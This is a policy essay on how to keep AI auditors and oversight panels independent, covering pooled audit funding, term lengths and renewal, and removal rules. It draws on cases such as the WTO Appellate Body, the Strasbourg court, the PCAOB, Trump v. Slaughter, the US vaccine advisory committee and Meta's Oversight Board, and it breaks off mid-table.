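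A third version would need no legislation. Koivula and Tlaie, writing in Tech Policy Press, propose that the leading companies contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, run by an independent non-profit that would select and pay the assessors. They estimate that each top company would contribute $10 million to $50 million, based on 2025 spending. They chose a non-profit partly because competitors who pool money can face antitrust problems. Voluntary funds share a weakness with the trust through which Meta finances its Oversight Board. The trust keeps the money separate from Meta but relies on the company to replenish it.

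### Objections to a pooled fund

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. The Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues estimate benefits of $7,300, though they warn that the figures rest on strong assumptions. Koivula and Tlaie note that the contributions they propose are in the same range as the audit fees of large American listed companies. The objection is harder to answer for small companies. If the fund charged every business that uses AI in a sensitive setting, as Kalkar and colleagues eventually want, a school software firm might owe more than it could afford unless the sliding scale lowered its fee substantially.

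Delay is a more serious problem, because leading AI companies release a new model about every two months, by Kalkar and colleagues' count. If the administrator had to invite bids, check for conflicts of interest and hear objections before every release, the audit might start after the model was on sale. The administrator could instead assign an auditor to each developer for a year or more. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for work such as financial auditing, where a new auditor needs time to learn the client's books. The auditor might grow friendly with the developer's staff over that time, but the developer would have no say in whether the auditor stayed.

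A pooled fund also concentrates power in its administrator. When companies choose their evaluators, a strict evaluator that loses one client may find another. Under a pooled fund, an evaluator could lose all its work at once if the administrator judged its methods unsound, and evaluators might try to guess which methods the administrator liked. A government that disliked bad news about its national champions would need to influence only one office. The Federation of American Scientists itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which is a problem for its proposal to create a federal clearinghouse.

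Supporters can reply that the fund's rules would limit this power. Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve the budget, independent auditors to examine the accounts every year, and open competitions to award some of the money to new evaluators. Keeping findings from the administrator would also help, because it could not easily punish evaluators without knowing what each had reported. Published audits would weaken that protection, as would the quality reviews that the administrator is supposed to consider when assigning work. A body outside the federal government would be less exposed to ministers' influence but would still need a law to make companies pay.

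Scholl also objects that random assignment destroys competition. An auditor that gets the same amount of work however good it is has no reason to invent better tests, which are badly needed. This is a fair criticism of a pure lottery, but Gujarat's accuracy pay suggests that auditors could compete to satisfy the fund instead of the client. Accuracy pay worked there because a second team could re-measure the same chimney. An administrator could re-run an AI test on the same version of a model and compare the results, but no repeat measurement can settle whether a company's safety plan is adequate.

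The shortage of auditors may be the biggest obstacle. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them applied than the researchers needed. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model in depth, and four of them now have agreements with OpenAI. If recusals removed two, the administrator would have few left to assign at random. Scarcity does help auditors in one way, because an evaluator in short supply can afford to lose a client, which makes B smaller. But there are also very few developers, and each would soon hear that an evaluator was difficult.

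Kalkar and colleagues would let specialists form consortia, with one lead organisation accountable for the result, and would spend part of the fund on training and shared methods. That will take years, so a regulator that wanted something sooner could let companies choose their auditors and repeat a random fifth of the work, which takes far fewer people than reassigning every audit. Duflo and colleagues would expect this to have only a modest effect, because the most lenient auditors would still attract the most clients.

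## Length and renewal of terms of office

A panel member who hopes for a second term has an incentive to please whoever makes the appointment, just as an auditor that hopes for repeat business has an incentive to go easy on its client. The strength of the member's incentive depends on how long terms last, whether they can be renewed, and whether they all end together or a few at a time (staggered terms).

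Long terms let members learn the work and outlast the government that appointed them, but they make appointers wait longer to replace members who turn out to be lazy or out of date.

### The price of a second term

Suppose a panel member thinks the appointer is wrong about something. If members weighed only their own interests, this one would vote against the appointer when

V > d × W

V is the value to a member of voting according to their own judgment, including self-respect and standing among colleagues. W is the value to them of another term, and d is how much that vote would reduce their chance of reappointment.

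Suppose a member values a second term at $200,000 and has an 80 percent chance of getting it by voting with the appointer, but a 50 percent chance by voting against. A member who disagrees with the appointer then gives up an expected 0.3 × $200,000, or $60,000, by voting honestly. Many people would accept that loss on a question of life and death, but fewer would over the wording of a paragraph, so renewal pressure probably leads to small concessions more often than large reversals.

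The size of d shrinks if the appointer cannot tell how each member voted, is likely to be out of office when the term ends, or is divided. For example, the International Labour Organization's legal experts serve renewable terms, but the employers who disliked their reading of the right to strike held only a quarter of the votes on the body that reappoints them.

A single non-renewable term sets W to zero, so the honest vote costs nothing. The pressure can return through later employment, because a member who leaves office at 50 still needs work, and the appointer may have jobs to offer. The condition then becomes

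V > d × W + e × J

where J is the value of the later job and e is the fall in the chance of getting it. If the job is worth $1 million and an unwelcome vote lowers the chance by ten percentage points, the vote costs $100,000, which is more than the renewal pressure in the first example. A single term can even make this worse, since every member knows from the first day that they will have to find something else. Rules on later employment are therefore part of the term, though people often treat them as a detail.

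### How quickly a new appointer gains a majority

Staggered terms protect the body as a whole because a new appointer must wait longer to fill a majority of its seats. If three of nine seats fall vacant every three years, a new appointer needs two rounds to fill a majority of five. This takes just over three years if the appointer takes office the day before a round, and nearly six if they take office the day after one.

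If appointments are made in rounds three years apart, a government that lasts four years makes two rounds only if the first falls within its first year. The chance of that is one in three if the government takes office at a random point in the cycle. If all nine members instead have two-year terms that end together, any government that lasts two years can replace the whole body in a single decision.

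If appointing a majority of a body's members takes k rounds and the rounds are g years apart, a new appointer waits between (k − 1) × g and k × g years to have chosen a majority.

| Seats and rounds | Rounds needed for a majority | Wait for a new appointer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seats, 3 replaced every 3 years | 2 | Just over 3 to 6 years |
| 9 seats, 1 replaced every year | 5 | Just over 4 to 5 years |
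| 9 seats, all replaced every 2 years | 1 | Up to 2 years |
| 60 seats, 15 replaced every year | 3 | Just over 2 to 3 years |

Frequent small rounds of appointments make it easier to predict how long a new appointer must wait to gain a majority. Calculations of this wait assume that nobody resigns or dies before their term ends, that the new appointer starts with no sympathisers on the body, and that appointees vote as their appointer hopes, which they often don't.

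### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank lends money for development projects such as roads and dams. In 1993 it created the Inspection Panel, which investigates complaints from communities that say the Bank harmed them by breaking its own policies. The Panel had received 186 complaints by May 2026, according to *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (Global Issues, 2026) by Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, two law professors who were involved in setting up the Panel. The Panel reports its findings to the Bank's executive directors, who represent the member governments and decide what to do.

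The World Bank (2025) restated the Panel's rules in a resolution that March. The three members each serve one five-year term. Anyone who has worked for the Bank Group, even as a consultant, must wait two years before joining the Panel, and nobody who has served on the Panel may work for the Bank Group afterwards. The executive directors can remove a member early only for cause. The founders staggered the seats by giving the first three members terms of three, four and five years.

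Together, these rules make W zero and remove J for any job at the Bank, but they do not cover jobs with the governments that borrow from it. A single term prevents management from rewarding a lenient report with reappointment. However, the Bank's President, who heads the management that the Panel investigates, nominates the members and can still propose people likely to be lenient.

The limits on members did not apply to the Panel's staff. In February 2014 the executive directors approved the Panel's own proposal to let its executive secretary come from Bank management and return there after five years. Accountability Counsel objected in *2014 Inspection Panel Secretariat Crisis* that this "opened a revolving door" between investigators and the people they investigate. The objection is sound, because staff support every investigation and will usually know the files better than the members.

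Other development banks have similar bodies, but they differ on renewal. *Task Force on Integration of the World Bank Group Independent Accountability Mechanisms* (2026), a draft report by the World Bank Group Task Force for the Bank's boards, compares them.

| Office | Term | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank, Inspection Panel member | 5 years | None |
| Asian Development Bank, chair of the compliance panel | 5 years | None |
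| Asian Development Bank, head of dispute resolution | 3 years | Possible extension of 2 years |
| African Development Bank, director | 6 years | None |
| European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, head | 4 years | Once |
| Inter-American Development Bank, director | 5 years | Once |

The Task Force found that allowing a second term can keep a leader who has proved capable, but creates at least the appearance of a conflict of interest during the first. It suggested that a selection panel drawn from several groups could decide on renewals. Because the panel's members would have different interests, a leader would find it harder to win a second term by pleasing any one of them.

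In June 2026 the World Bank Group's boards approved a merger of the Inspection Panel and two related bodies (World Bank, 2026). One director general will head the new body for a non-renewable five-year term and cannot take a Bank Group job afterwards, according to the job advertisement, *Director General, WBG Independent Accountability Mechanism* (World Bank, 2026).

The merger keeps the Panel's rules on renewal and later jobs but may end its staggered terms, since a body with one person at the top changes its whole leadership every five years. Bradlow and Hunter had proposed a three-member panel with staggered six-year terms, arguing that three people withstand pressure from management better than one. After the decision, Bradlow said it was unclear whether the new structure would include a truly independent panel, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms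 merger* (2026).

The merger also shows that a fixed term protects members only while their body exists. The Bank could not dismiss a member for an unwelcome report, but the 2025 resolution made each member's term "subject to the continuity of the inspection function", so members could still lose their seats if the Bank closed the Panel. The new director general's duties include managing that closure. There is no sign that the boards acted to punish a finding, and the existing bodies continue their cases in the meantime.

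### A blocked renewal at the World Trade Organization

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) resembles a court much more closely. It had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal in a trade dispute between governments. Members served four-year terms, renewable once, according to Good Authority's *The U.S. is causing a major controversy in the World Trade Organization*. Appointments and renewals needed consensus, so any government could block them.

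On 12 May 2016 the United States announced that it would block a second term on the WTO Appellate Body for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because of his part in decisions it disagreed with. *United States Blocks Reappointment of WTO Appellate Body Member* (2016) notes that some of those decisions did not involve the United States, and that the US trade office denied acting because it had lost. The six other members wrote that the veto put governments' trust in their independence at risk (Kanth, 2016, *AB members challenge US over reappointment of Seung Wha Chang*). At a meeting on 23 May the European Union, Brazil, India, Nigeria and others supported a second term for Chang, but the United States did not change its position (Kanth, 2016, *Isolated US, still vetoes Chang reappointment to AB*).

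Appellate Body reports did not reveal individual members' opinions, and three members decided each case, so the United States was holding one person responsible for collective rulings. In the inequality, d then depended on which cases a member happened to hear rather than on how they voted. A member could lower the risk only by steering the group away from rulings that a powerful government would dislike. *Application of the Judicial Trilemma to the WTO Dispute Settlement System* (2017) describes other governments' deep concern about the use of renewals to criticise particular reports.

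In October 2016 Brazil, India, South Korea and Mexico proposed that future members serve a single term. The United States replied that this would "fix something we don't agree is a problem" (Raja 2016). Its position had some logic, because if renewal is automatic or impossible, governments have no ordinary way to drop a member who does the job badly. But the power to refuse renewal also let one government drop a member whose work most others thought was good.

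The United States then stopped new appointments too. Cox lists four people it blocked between 2011 and 2018, one of them an American, Jennifer Hillman. Nobody replaced members whose terms ended, and after 10 December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body had too few members to hear an appeal. On 25 September 2026 the United States blocked the selection process for the hundredth time (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). A government that loses a case can still appeal "into the void", as the WTO's head put it (*WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). Some WTO members, including China, Brazil and the EU, have used a substitute arbitration scheme since 2020.

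Single terms would have prevented the punishment of Chang, but not the collapse. Staggered terms only slowed the collapse, because the seats emptied one at a time. A rule that members stay in office until a successor arrives, as judges at the European Court of Human Rights do, would have helped. But an appointer who can replace an overstaying member at any moment effectively has that member on probation. A better safeguard would let a different body fill any seat that has been empty for, say, six months.

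### Strasbourg's move to single terms

The best evidence on renewal comes from a full court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. It has one judge for each member state of the Council of Europe. Each state proposes three candidates, and the Council's parliamentary assembly elects one. Judges take part in cases against their own country, so any favouritism towards the state that nominated them can show in their votes.

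Until 2010, judges served six-year terms and could stand again only if their government renominated them. A reform that year introduced single nine-year terms, which applied immediately to sitting judges. If it had applied only to new judges, any change in judges' behaviour might have come from governments choosing different people.

Judges favoured their nominating states significantly less once they could no longer seek reappointment. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, found that after the reform judges also wrote more separate opinions, which they may add to a judgment. More of these opinions criticised the judge's own state and fewer defended it. Judges on single terms were also more likely to treat a violation as a sign of a wider problem and to advise their state on how to fix it.

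Neither result shows that the judgments became more accurate. A judge who defends the home government may be right, and may understand its law better than colleagues do. The reform also lengthened terms by half, so the added security may explain part of the change. Still, both the votes and the written arguments moved in the direction that the inequality predicts.

Stiansen, in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, points out that a state may also reward a loyal judge with a different appointment (the J term). The measured fall suggests that such rewards did not fully replace reappointment in Strasbourg, perhaps because it is difficult for a government to promise a post nine years ahead, and even more difficult to keep that promise.

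Research on the EU's Court of Justice, whose judges still serve renewable six-year terms, gives mixed evidence on whether renewal weakens independence. *Shaping the Bench* examined reappointments there and found that governments considered both a judge's ideology and the judge's influence on the law. Judges whom colleagues had chosen for important positions were more likely to stay. An earlier version of the study concluded that this challenges the belief that renewable terms weaken independence, because governments were indirectly relying on the opinion of a judge's peers.

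That conclusion seems too generous to renewal. The same study found that secret voting did not protect judges from losing their seats over ideology, so governments worked out where their judges stood. It also explains which judges governments keep, but the evidence on how judges behave when they cannot be reappointed comes from the Strasbourg reform. The finding on influence is still useful, because it suggests that renewal rewards good work when the appointer has a credible signal of quality from someone else.

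### Terms on AI bodies

Members of the EU's Scientific Panel and Advisory Forum serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times, and members of the UN panel serve three-year terms. The usual defence of short terms is that expertise in AI dates quickly. At a rate of about one major AI release every two months, a panel member who served nine years, as judges on the European Court of Human Rights do, would see more than fifty releases.

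The argument is good, but it supports regular recruitment more than short terms. Suppose the European Commission gave its 60 experts single four-year terms and replaced 15 of them every year. Members would have served two years on average, compared with one year if two-year terms all ended together and nobody returned. But three-quarters of the panel would carry over at each round, and a new Commission would need three rounds, or between two and three years, to choose a majority. The Commission could also bring in temporary specialists when new techniques appeared.

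Short terms also waste experience. If a newcomer needs six months to learn the panel's procedures and what it may ask of companies, that takes up a quarter of a two-year term but only an eighth of a four-year one. Renewal would retain the experience, but an expert who wanted to serve six years in two-year terms would have to satisfy the Commission twice to be reappointed.

That pressure is probably milder than it was for Strasbourg judges. Panel members keep their main jobs, so another term brings them some standing and access to information, but they do not depend on it for a living. But a judge has to vote on each case, while an expert panel that warns regulators about risks can give in to the pressure by staying quiet. Outsiders cannot count the warnings it withholds.

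The UN panel's members all serve the same term, which ends in February 2029. Secretary-General António Guterres, who proposed the first members, leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will propose the entire second panel if the same procedure applies again. Giving some of the next members two-year terms and others four-year terms would stagger later appointments.

Rules on later employment need more adjustment. The Inspection Panel bars its members from ever working for the Bank afterwards because the Bank both appoints them and is the body they investigate. An AI panel would be appointed by one organisation and investigate others, and the most valuable jobs are usually at the companies. A lifetime ban deters few World Bank candidates, since the Bank asks applicants for the new director general's post to have at least 20 years' experience. It would deter a 30-year-old machine-learning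 researcher, who would be giving up most of a career.

A cooling-off period is more realistic, but the delay alone leaves most of the temptation in place. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a $1 million job that starts in two years is still worth about $826,000 today. The period helps mainly because companies find it hard to promise a job so far ahead and because the member's inside knowledge becomes outdated.

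Evaluators who work inside AI companies have the shortest terms. Some of OpenAI's assessments last only weeks or months, and the company can decide whether to offer another, so the company being evaluated appoints its evaluators for renewable terms. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks whether outside checkers are "neither paid by the organisation nor answerable to it", even when they work in its building. It notes that Anthropic has promised to make its evaluators' access permanent. That would remove the concern about renewal only if the access belonged to a particular evaluator, because a company that must always admit someone could still replace an evaluator who wrote an unfavourable report.

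## Removing members and withdrawing an auditor's approval

How well a fixed term protects a panel member depends on the rules for removal, because an appointer who can dismiss members at any time does not have to wait for their terms to end. Auditing firms face a similar risk, since a government that approves a firm can usually suspend or withdraw that approval.

### Who decides that a member must go

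An appointer who can remove members at will needs no reason and no one else's consent. Removal for cause is allowed only for listed reasons, which in American laws are usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Other rules require a third party's consent. For example, an old American law let the president dismiss certain postmasters only if the Senate agreed. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1926, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

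A rule requiring cause for removal gives members little protection if the appointer also judges whether the cause exists. In August 2025 President Trump announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denied. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the administration had failed to let her argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The rule protected Cook because judges were willing to check how the president had used it. Requiring the Senate's consent has a similar weakness, since a Senate controlled by the president's party may agree to most dismissals.

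The power to dismiss members can affect their conduct even if nobody uses it. A member paid $200,000 a year with three years left to serve has $600,000 at stake. If publishing an unwelcome finding would raise the chance of dismissal by ten percentage points, it would cost that member an expected $60,000. Members who foresee this may soften the finding, and the appointer then has no reason to dismiss anyone. The body would have no dismissals on record, just as it would if the appointer respected its independence.

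Removal at will has a serious argument in its favour. A chair who is timid, slow or mistaken has committed no misconduct, so a strict for-cause rule keeps that person in office for the full term. Voters cannot dismiss a regulator themselves, and they can fairly blame a president or minister for a regulator's failures only if that politician could have done something about them.

### How the US audit regulator lost its protection

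Congress gave PCAOB members unusually strong protection from removal when it created the board in 2002. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the five members to staggered five-year terms. At first, the SEC could dismiss a member only if it found, after a hearing, that the member had wilfully broken the law, wilfully abused the position, or failed without reasonable excuse to enforce the rules. Both sides in the later lawsuit agreed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. To force out a board member, a president would therefore have had to show that the commissioners' refusal to dismiss that member amounted to something like neglect.

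PCAOB inspectors criticised the work of Beckstead and Watts, an auditing firm in Nevada, and began a formal investigation. The firm and a non-profit to which it belonged sued, arguing that the board was unconstitutional. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that two layers of protection from removal left the president unable to oversee officials who enforce federal law. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that when nobody is clearly in charge, the public cannot tell whom to blame. The Court struck out the removal clause but left the board in place, so the SEC has since been able to dismiss members at will.

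The SEC first used this power in 2021, a few months after Joe Biden became president. On 4 June it announced that it had removed the chair, William Duhnke, and would seek candidates for all five seats (SEC, 2021). Duhnke's term had 16 months left, and three other members had terms ending between 2023 and 2025. Progressive critics had urged the SEC to dismiss the whole board, and Duhnke had been accused of "deliberate inaction", according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Removes PCAOB Chairman Duhnke, Seeks to Fill All Board Member Positions*. If the critics were right, the old for-cause rule might have protected Duhnke even though he was not doing his job, because the SEC would have had to prove that he had no reasonable excuse.

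Two Republican commissioners voted against the removal. In *Statement by Commissioner Peirce and Commissioner Roisman on The Commission's Actions*, Peirce and Roisman (2021) accepted that the removal was lawful but called it a "troubling precedent". They warned that the SEC might start replacing the board with every change of administration, which would defeat the purpose of staggered terms and discourage good candidates.

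Their warning has largely come true. Erica Williams, the next permanent chair, resigned in July 2025, six months after Trump returned to office, reportedly because the new SEC chairman had asked her to, so the SEC did not have to dismiss her. On 30 January 2026 the SEC (2026) appointed a new chair and three new members, while three sitting members left. One of the new members, Mark Calabria, held a senior post in the White House budget office at the time.

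The SEC can also put pressure on the board through its budget and pay. Eight days before the appointments, the SEC (2026) cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4 percent, the chair's pay by 52 percent and the other members' pay by 42 percent. The SEC's chairman called this fiscal discipline and said the board's mission remained crucial. In 2010 the Court doubted that the SEC could control individual members through the budget, since it would have to harm the whole board to reach one of them. The doubt is reasonable, and lower pay means that members have less to lose by dismissal. But pay cuts limit the candidates to people who can afford the job, and they show the remaining members what the SEC thinks of them.

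In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work into the SEC, but the plan failed when the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. These events don't prove that inspectors have become more lenient, but an AI regulator modeled on the PCAOB would copy a board whose members no longer have the protection that Congress designed for them.

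### Trump v. Slaughter and a federal AI regulator

In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. They had seven-year terms and were protected from dismissal without cause. Their dismissal letters cited no misconduct, only that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued to get her job back.

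On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the FTC's for-cause removal rule violated the Constitution. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld the same rule and supported independent agencies for ninety years. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone else who exercises it must answer to the president and be removable by the president. In Cook's case, decided the same day, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". The dissenters in *Slaughter* argued that the Constitution has no general rule on removal, that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, and that the majority had no principled reason to exempt the Federal Reserve.

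The decision directly concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. This would remove the PCAOB's last layer of protection from the president.

| Period | SEC's power over PCAOB members | President's power over SEC commissioners |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2010 | Removal for listed causes, after a hearing | Removal for cause, as the parties to the 2010 case agreed |
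| 2010 to June 2026 | Removal at will | Removal for cause, on the same understanding |
| Since June 2026 | Removal at will | Probably removal at will |

If Congress created an AI safety commission that could license auditors, demand documents and fine developers, the president could probably dismiss its commissioners at will, even if the law restricted their removal. The Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a law against private parties, and all three tasks seem to fit that description. The exception for the Federal Reserve would not protect the commissioners, because it rests on historical tradition, which a new AI agency would lack.

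Making the commission a private non-profit would not avoid the problem either. Congress gave the PCAOB that legal form, but both sides in the 2010 case treated the board as part of the government because the government had created it, appointed its members and given it power over an industry. Brundage and colleagues' proposed "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit with government backing, so its members' protection from removal would depend heavily on who appointed them and whether the body could compel anyone to comply.

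The main federal proposals would not create an independent commission. As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, the FRONTIER AI Act would license IVOs through the Commerce Department, and a discussion draft from June 2026 would rely mainly on the department's AI testing centre. The president can already remove the Commerce Secretary at will, so *Slaughter* does not weaken these plans. But it makes it much harder to improve them in one obvious way, by moving licensing to a commission whose members are protected from removal at will.

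A body with no executive power may still have members protected from removal, because the Court left that part of *Humphrey's Executor* in place. Congress could probably give fixed, protected terms to a panel that only studied AI systems and advised legislators. The protection would be harder to defend if the panel could force companies to hand over models. One possible design would give a protected panel the right to publish its findings and require a separate regulator to respond publicly to each one. A president could then replace the regulator but could not make the panel withdraw its findings.

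Congress could also set a quorum, the number of members who must take part for a commission to act, or require more than a simple majority, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. On a five-seat commission divided between the parties, a four-vote rule would require the president's party to win at least one vote from the other party. But the president could dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty, as happened at the FTC, where only two Republicans remained. A rule that counted only the votes of members present would then not restrain the president's party, and a rule that always required four votes would stop the commission from acting.

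For AI, the effect of such a stoppage would depend on whether developers needed the commission's approval before releasing a model. If they could release models unless the commission objected, an empty commission would mean no checks. If they needed approval, an empty commission would block every release, and developers would soon press the president to fill the seats.

The ruling does not settle whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials appointed by an agency head, who might include the director of a testing office. It also does not govern how states protect their own officials, so California or Illinois could give an AI regulator secure terms if their state constitutions allow it.

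### The dismissal of 17 vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccine use since 1964. Federal law requires insurers to cover vaccines based on the committee's recommendations. On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. He cited their financial ties to drug companies and said he wanted to restore public trust. He began naming replacements two days later.

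The new committee changed the vaccine advice, and a lawsuit followed. The federal judge's ruling, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), lists three contested votes. The committee voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal, made COVID vaccination a matter for individual decision, and in December voted eight to three to do the same for hepatitis B vaccination of babies whose mothers test negative. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee.

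The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 new members, along with the committee's three votes and the January changes. He objected mainly to how Kennedy had filled the seats. He found that the government had replaced the members without the rigorous screening it had used for decades, and had probably broken the law that requires advisory committees to have a balanced membership. Rules on qualifications and balance can therefore make a purge less useful to the person who carries it out, even where members can be dismissed freely.

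The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. At the hearing on 6 October, the appeal court's chief judge said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address", according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The government's lawyer said the committee could not resume work because any new appointments might also be challenged in court. By late October the court had not ruled and the committee had not met since December 2025, according to The Defender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers as Lawsuit Challenging Previous Panel Members Drags*. The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy once led. On 30 October the health department invited nominations, with a deadline of 31 December, according to Demasi's *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP*.

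Many doctors stopped following the committee well before the court intervened. On 19 August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccination schedule. Kennedy called the list "corporate-friendly" the same day and warned that recommendations that differed from the CDC's list were not covered by the liability protection in a 1986 law. His warning gave doctors a financial reason to follow advice they no longer trusted, and the Academy's members needed legal as well as medical guidance.

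In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint vaccine recommendations, and several north-eastern states formed a similar group. In the State of Arizona's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), fourteen states and the governor of Pennsylvania asked the appeal court to uphold Murphy's ruling. New York joined other states in a separate lawsuit against Kennedy's changes shortly before the October hearing, according to The Defender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*.

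The paralysis affected patients' access to vaccines. The Food and Drug Administration approved a new Moderna flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over in August 2026, but the committee has made no recommendation on it. If it makes none by the end of the year, insurers may not have to cover the vaccine until January 2029. In some states pharmacists cannot give a vaccine that the committee has not recommended. These details come from *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, UA.News' summary of a Guardian story in which the vaccine law expert Dorit Reiss said that confidence in the committee's independence had suffered significantly.

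In polls by KFF, an American health research organisation, the share of adults who trusted the CDC for vaccine information also fell, from 63 percent in September 2023 to about half two years later. The dismissals cannot explain the whole decline, because part of it came before them, and the government also dismissed the CDC's director in August 2025. Still, the dismissals clearly did not restore trust, which Kennedy said was his aim.

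Supporters of the dismissals argue that they were nothing new. According to Malone and Malone, in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency removed the members of two scientific advisory committees in 2021, and a court rejected the challenge that followed. Robert Malone, one of the writers, was among Kennedy's appointees. Mass removal does have precedents on both sides of American politics, and the 2021 case did not lead states to form rival committees. But the agency had invited applications and let dismissed members reapply, whereas Kennedy had his first replacements within two days.

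The vaccine committee is therefore an imperfect test of mass removal, because the dismissals, the hurried selection and the changed advice all happened within a few months, and nobody can tell how much damage the dismissals alone did. Doctors might have accepted 17 new members with strong records in vaccine research. The evidence suggests that people judge a mass removal by what follows it, and that the professionals who rely on a body can abandon it quickly if they have another source of advice.

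Pediatricians could write their own vaccine schedule because medical journals publish most of the evidence on vaccines. If a government replaced its AI evaluators with loyalists, outside scientists might not be able to do the same work, because they would lack the necessary access to unreleased models and company records.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has gone further than most companies in giving up the power to dismiss the people who judge it. The company, then called Facebook, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, and the first members took office in 2020. The board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Its members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians from many countries.

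Meta funded the board through a trust, which owns a separate company that contracts with the members. Trustees approve the board's budget and formally appoint its members. They can dismiss a member only for breaking the code of conduct, and the board's charter forbids them to remove anyone because of a decision about content. This goes further than requiring a third party's consent, since Meta has no vote on removal. Members are paid on a fixed schedule that does not depend on their decisions.

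Meta's remaining influence is less direct. It chose the first trustees and the four co-chairs, who then worked with the company to select the other original members. A committee of the board now looks for new candidates. Members serve three-year terms and need the trustees' approval to serve again, up to a total of three terms. Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the board and a majority of the trustees, so the company cannot rewrite the removal rule alone.

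Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million. It cannot take back money it has irrevocably committed, so an unwelcome decision by the board does not endanger the current budget, but it could affect the next contribution. As the money runs down, Meta's opinion matters more to the board, much as an appointer's opinion matters more to a member whose term is about to end.

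Meta can't easily dismiss the board's members, but the board's powers are narrow. Its decision on whether a particular post stays up or comes down binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. Meta only has to respond to the board's wider recommendations, such as rewriting a rule on hate speech. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily, but it had no power to stop them.

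In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (July 2026), board members Yoshino and Lemos offer the board as a model for AI companies. They recommend that AI developers create outside bodies with irrevocable funding, global membership, and fixed, staggered terms that end early only for cause. These bodies would make specific decisions and publish their reasons. Companies would have to respond publicly to both binding decisions and advice, and the rules would have to distinguish the two. Yoshino and Lemos also want the standards to be outside the company's daily control, based on either commitments it has already made or international human rights law.

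They report that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. That figure is the board's own count, and the extent of partial adoption can vary widely. It also leaves out questions Meta never put to the board. The two writers have an obvious interest in the board's reputation, though they call the board "far from perfect".

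Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust shows how removal rules might apply to an AI developer. The Trust is a group of outsiders whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board. Yoshino and Lemos object that the Trust's governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders keep poorly understood powers to override it. The one-year terms are probably the least serious of these problems. The trustees elect their own successors, so the company cannot decline to renew a critic. A shareholder override could be worse than a weak removal rule, because it would let investors change the whole arrangement without dismissing anybody.

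A board of this kind would suit some AI questions better than others. Its members can rule on a post by reviewing it and using their judgement, but deciding whether a model is safe to release requires tests, staff and access, and a delay could cost the company far more. An AI developer might accept a binding ruling on whether it had broken its own published policy, but it would be much less likely to let a body it couldn't dismiss block a major release.

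### Withdrawing an auditor's approval

Governments remove auditors by cancelling their approval. California's SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to develop procedures by 1 January 2028 for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. The procedures must allow the agency to consider six things:

| Ground | Example of a careless auditor | How an agency could use it against an unwelcome one |
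|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow appropriate standards | Skips a required test | Chooses a strict reading of a vague standard |
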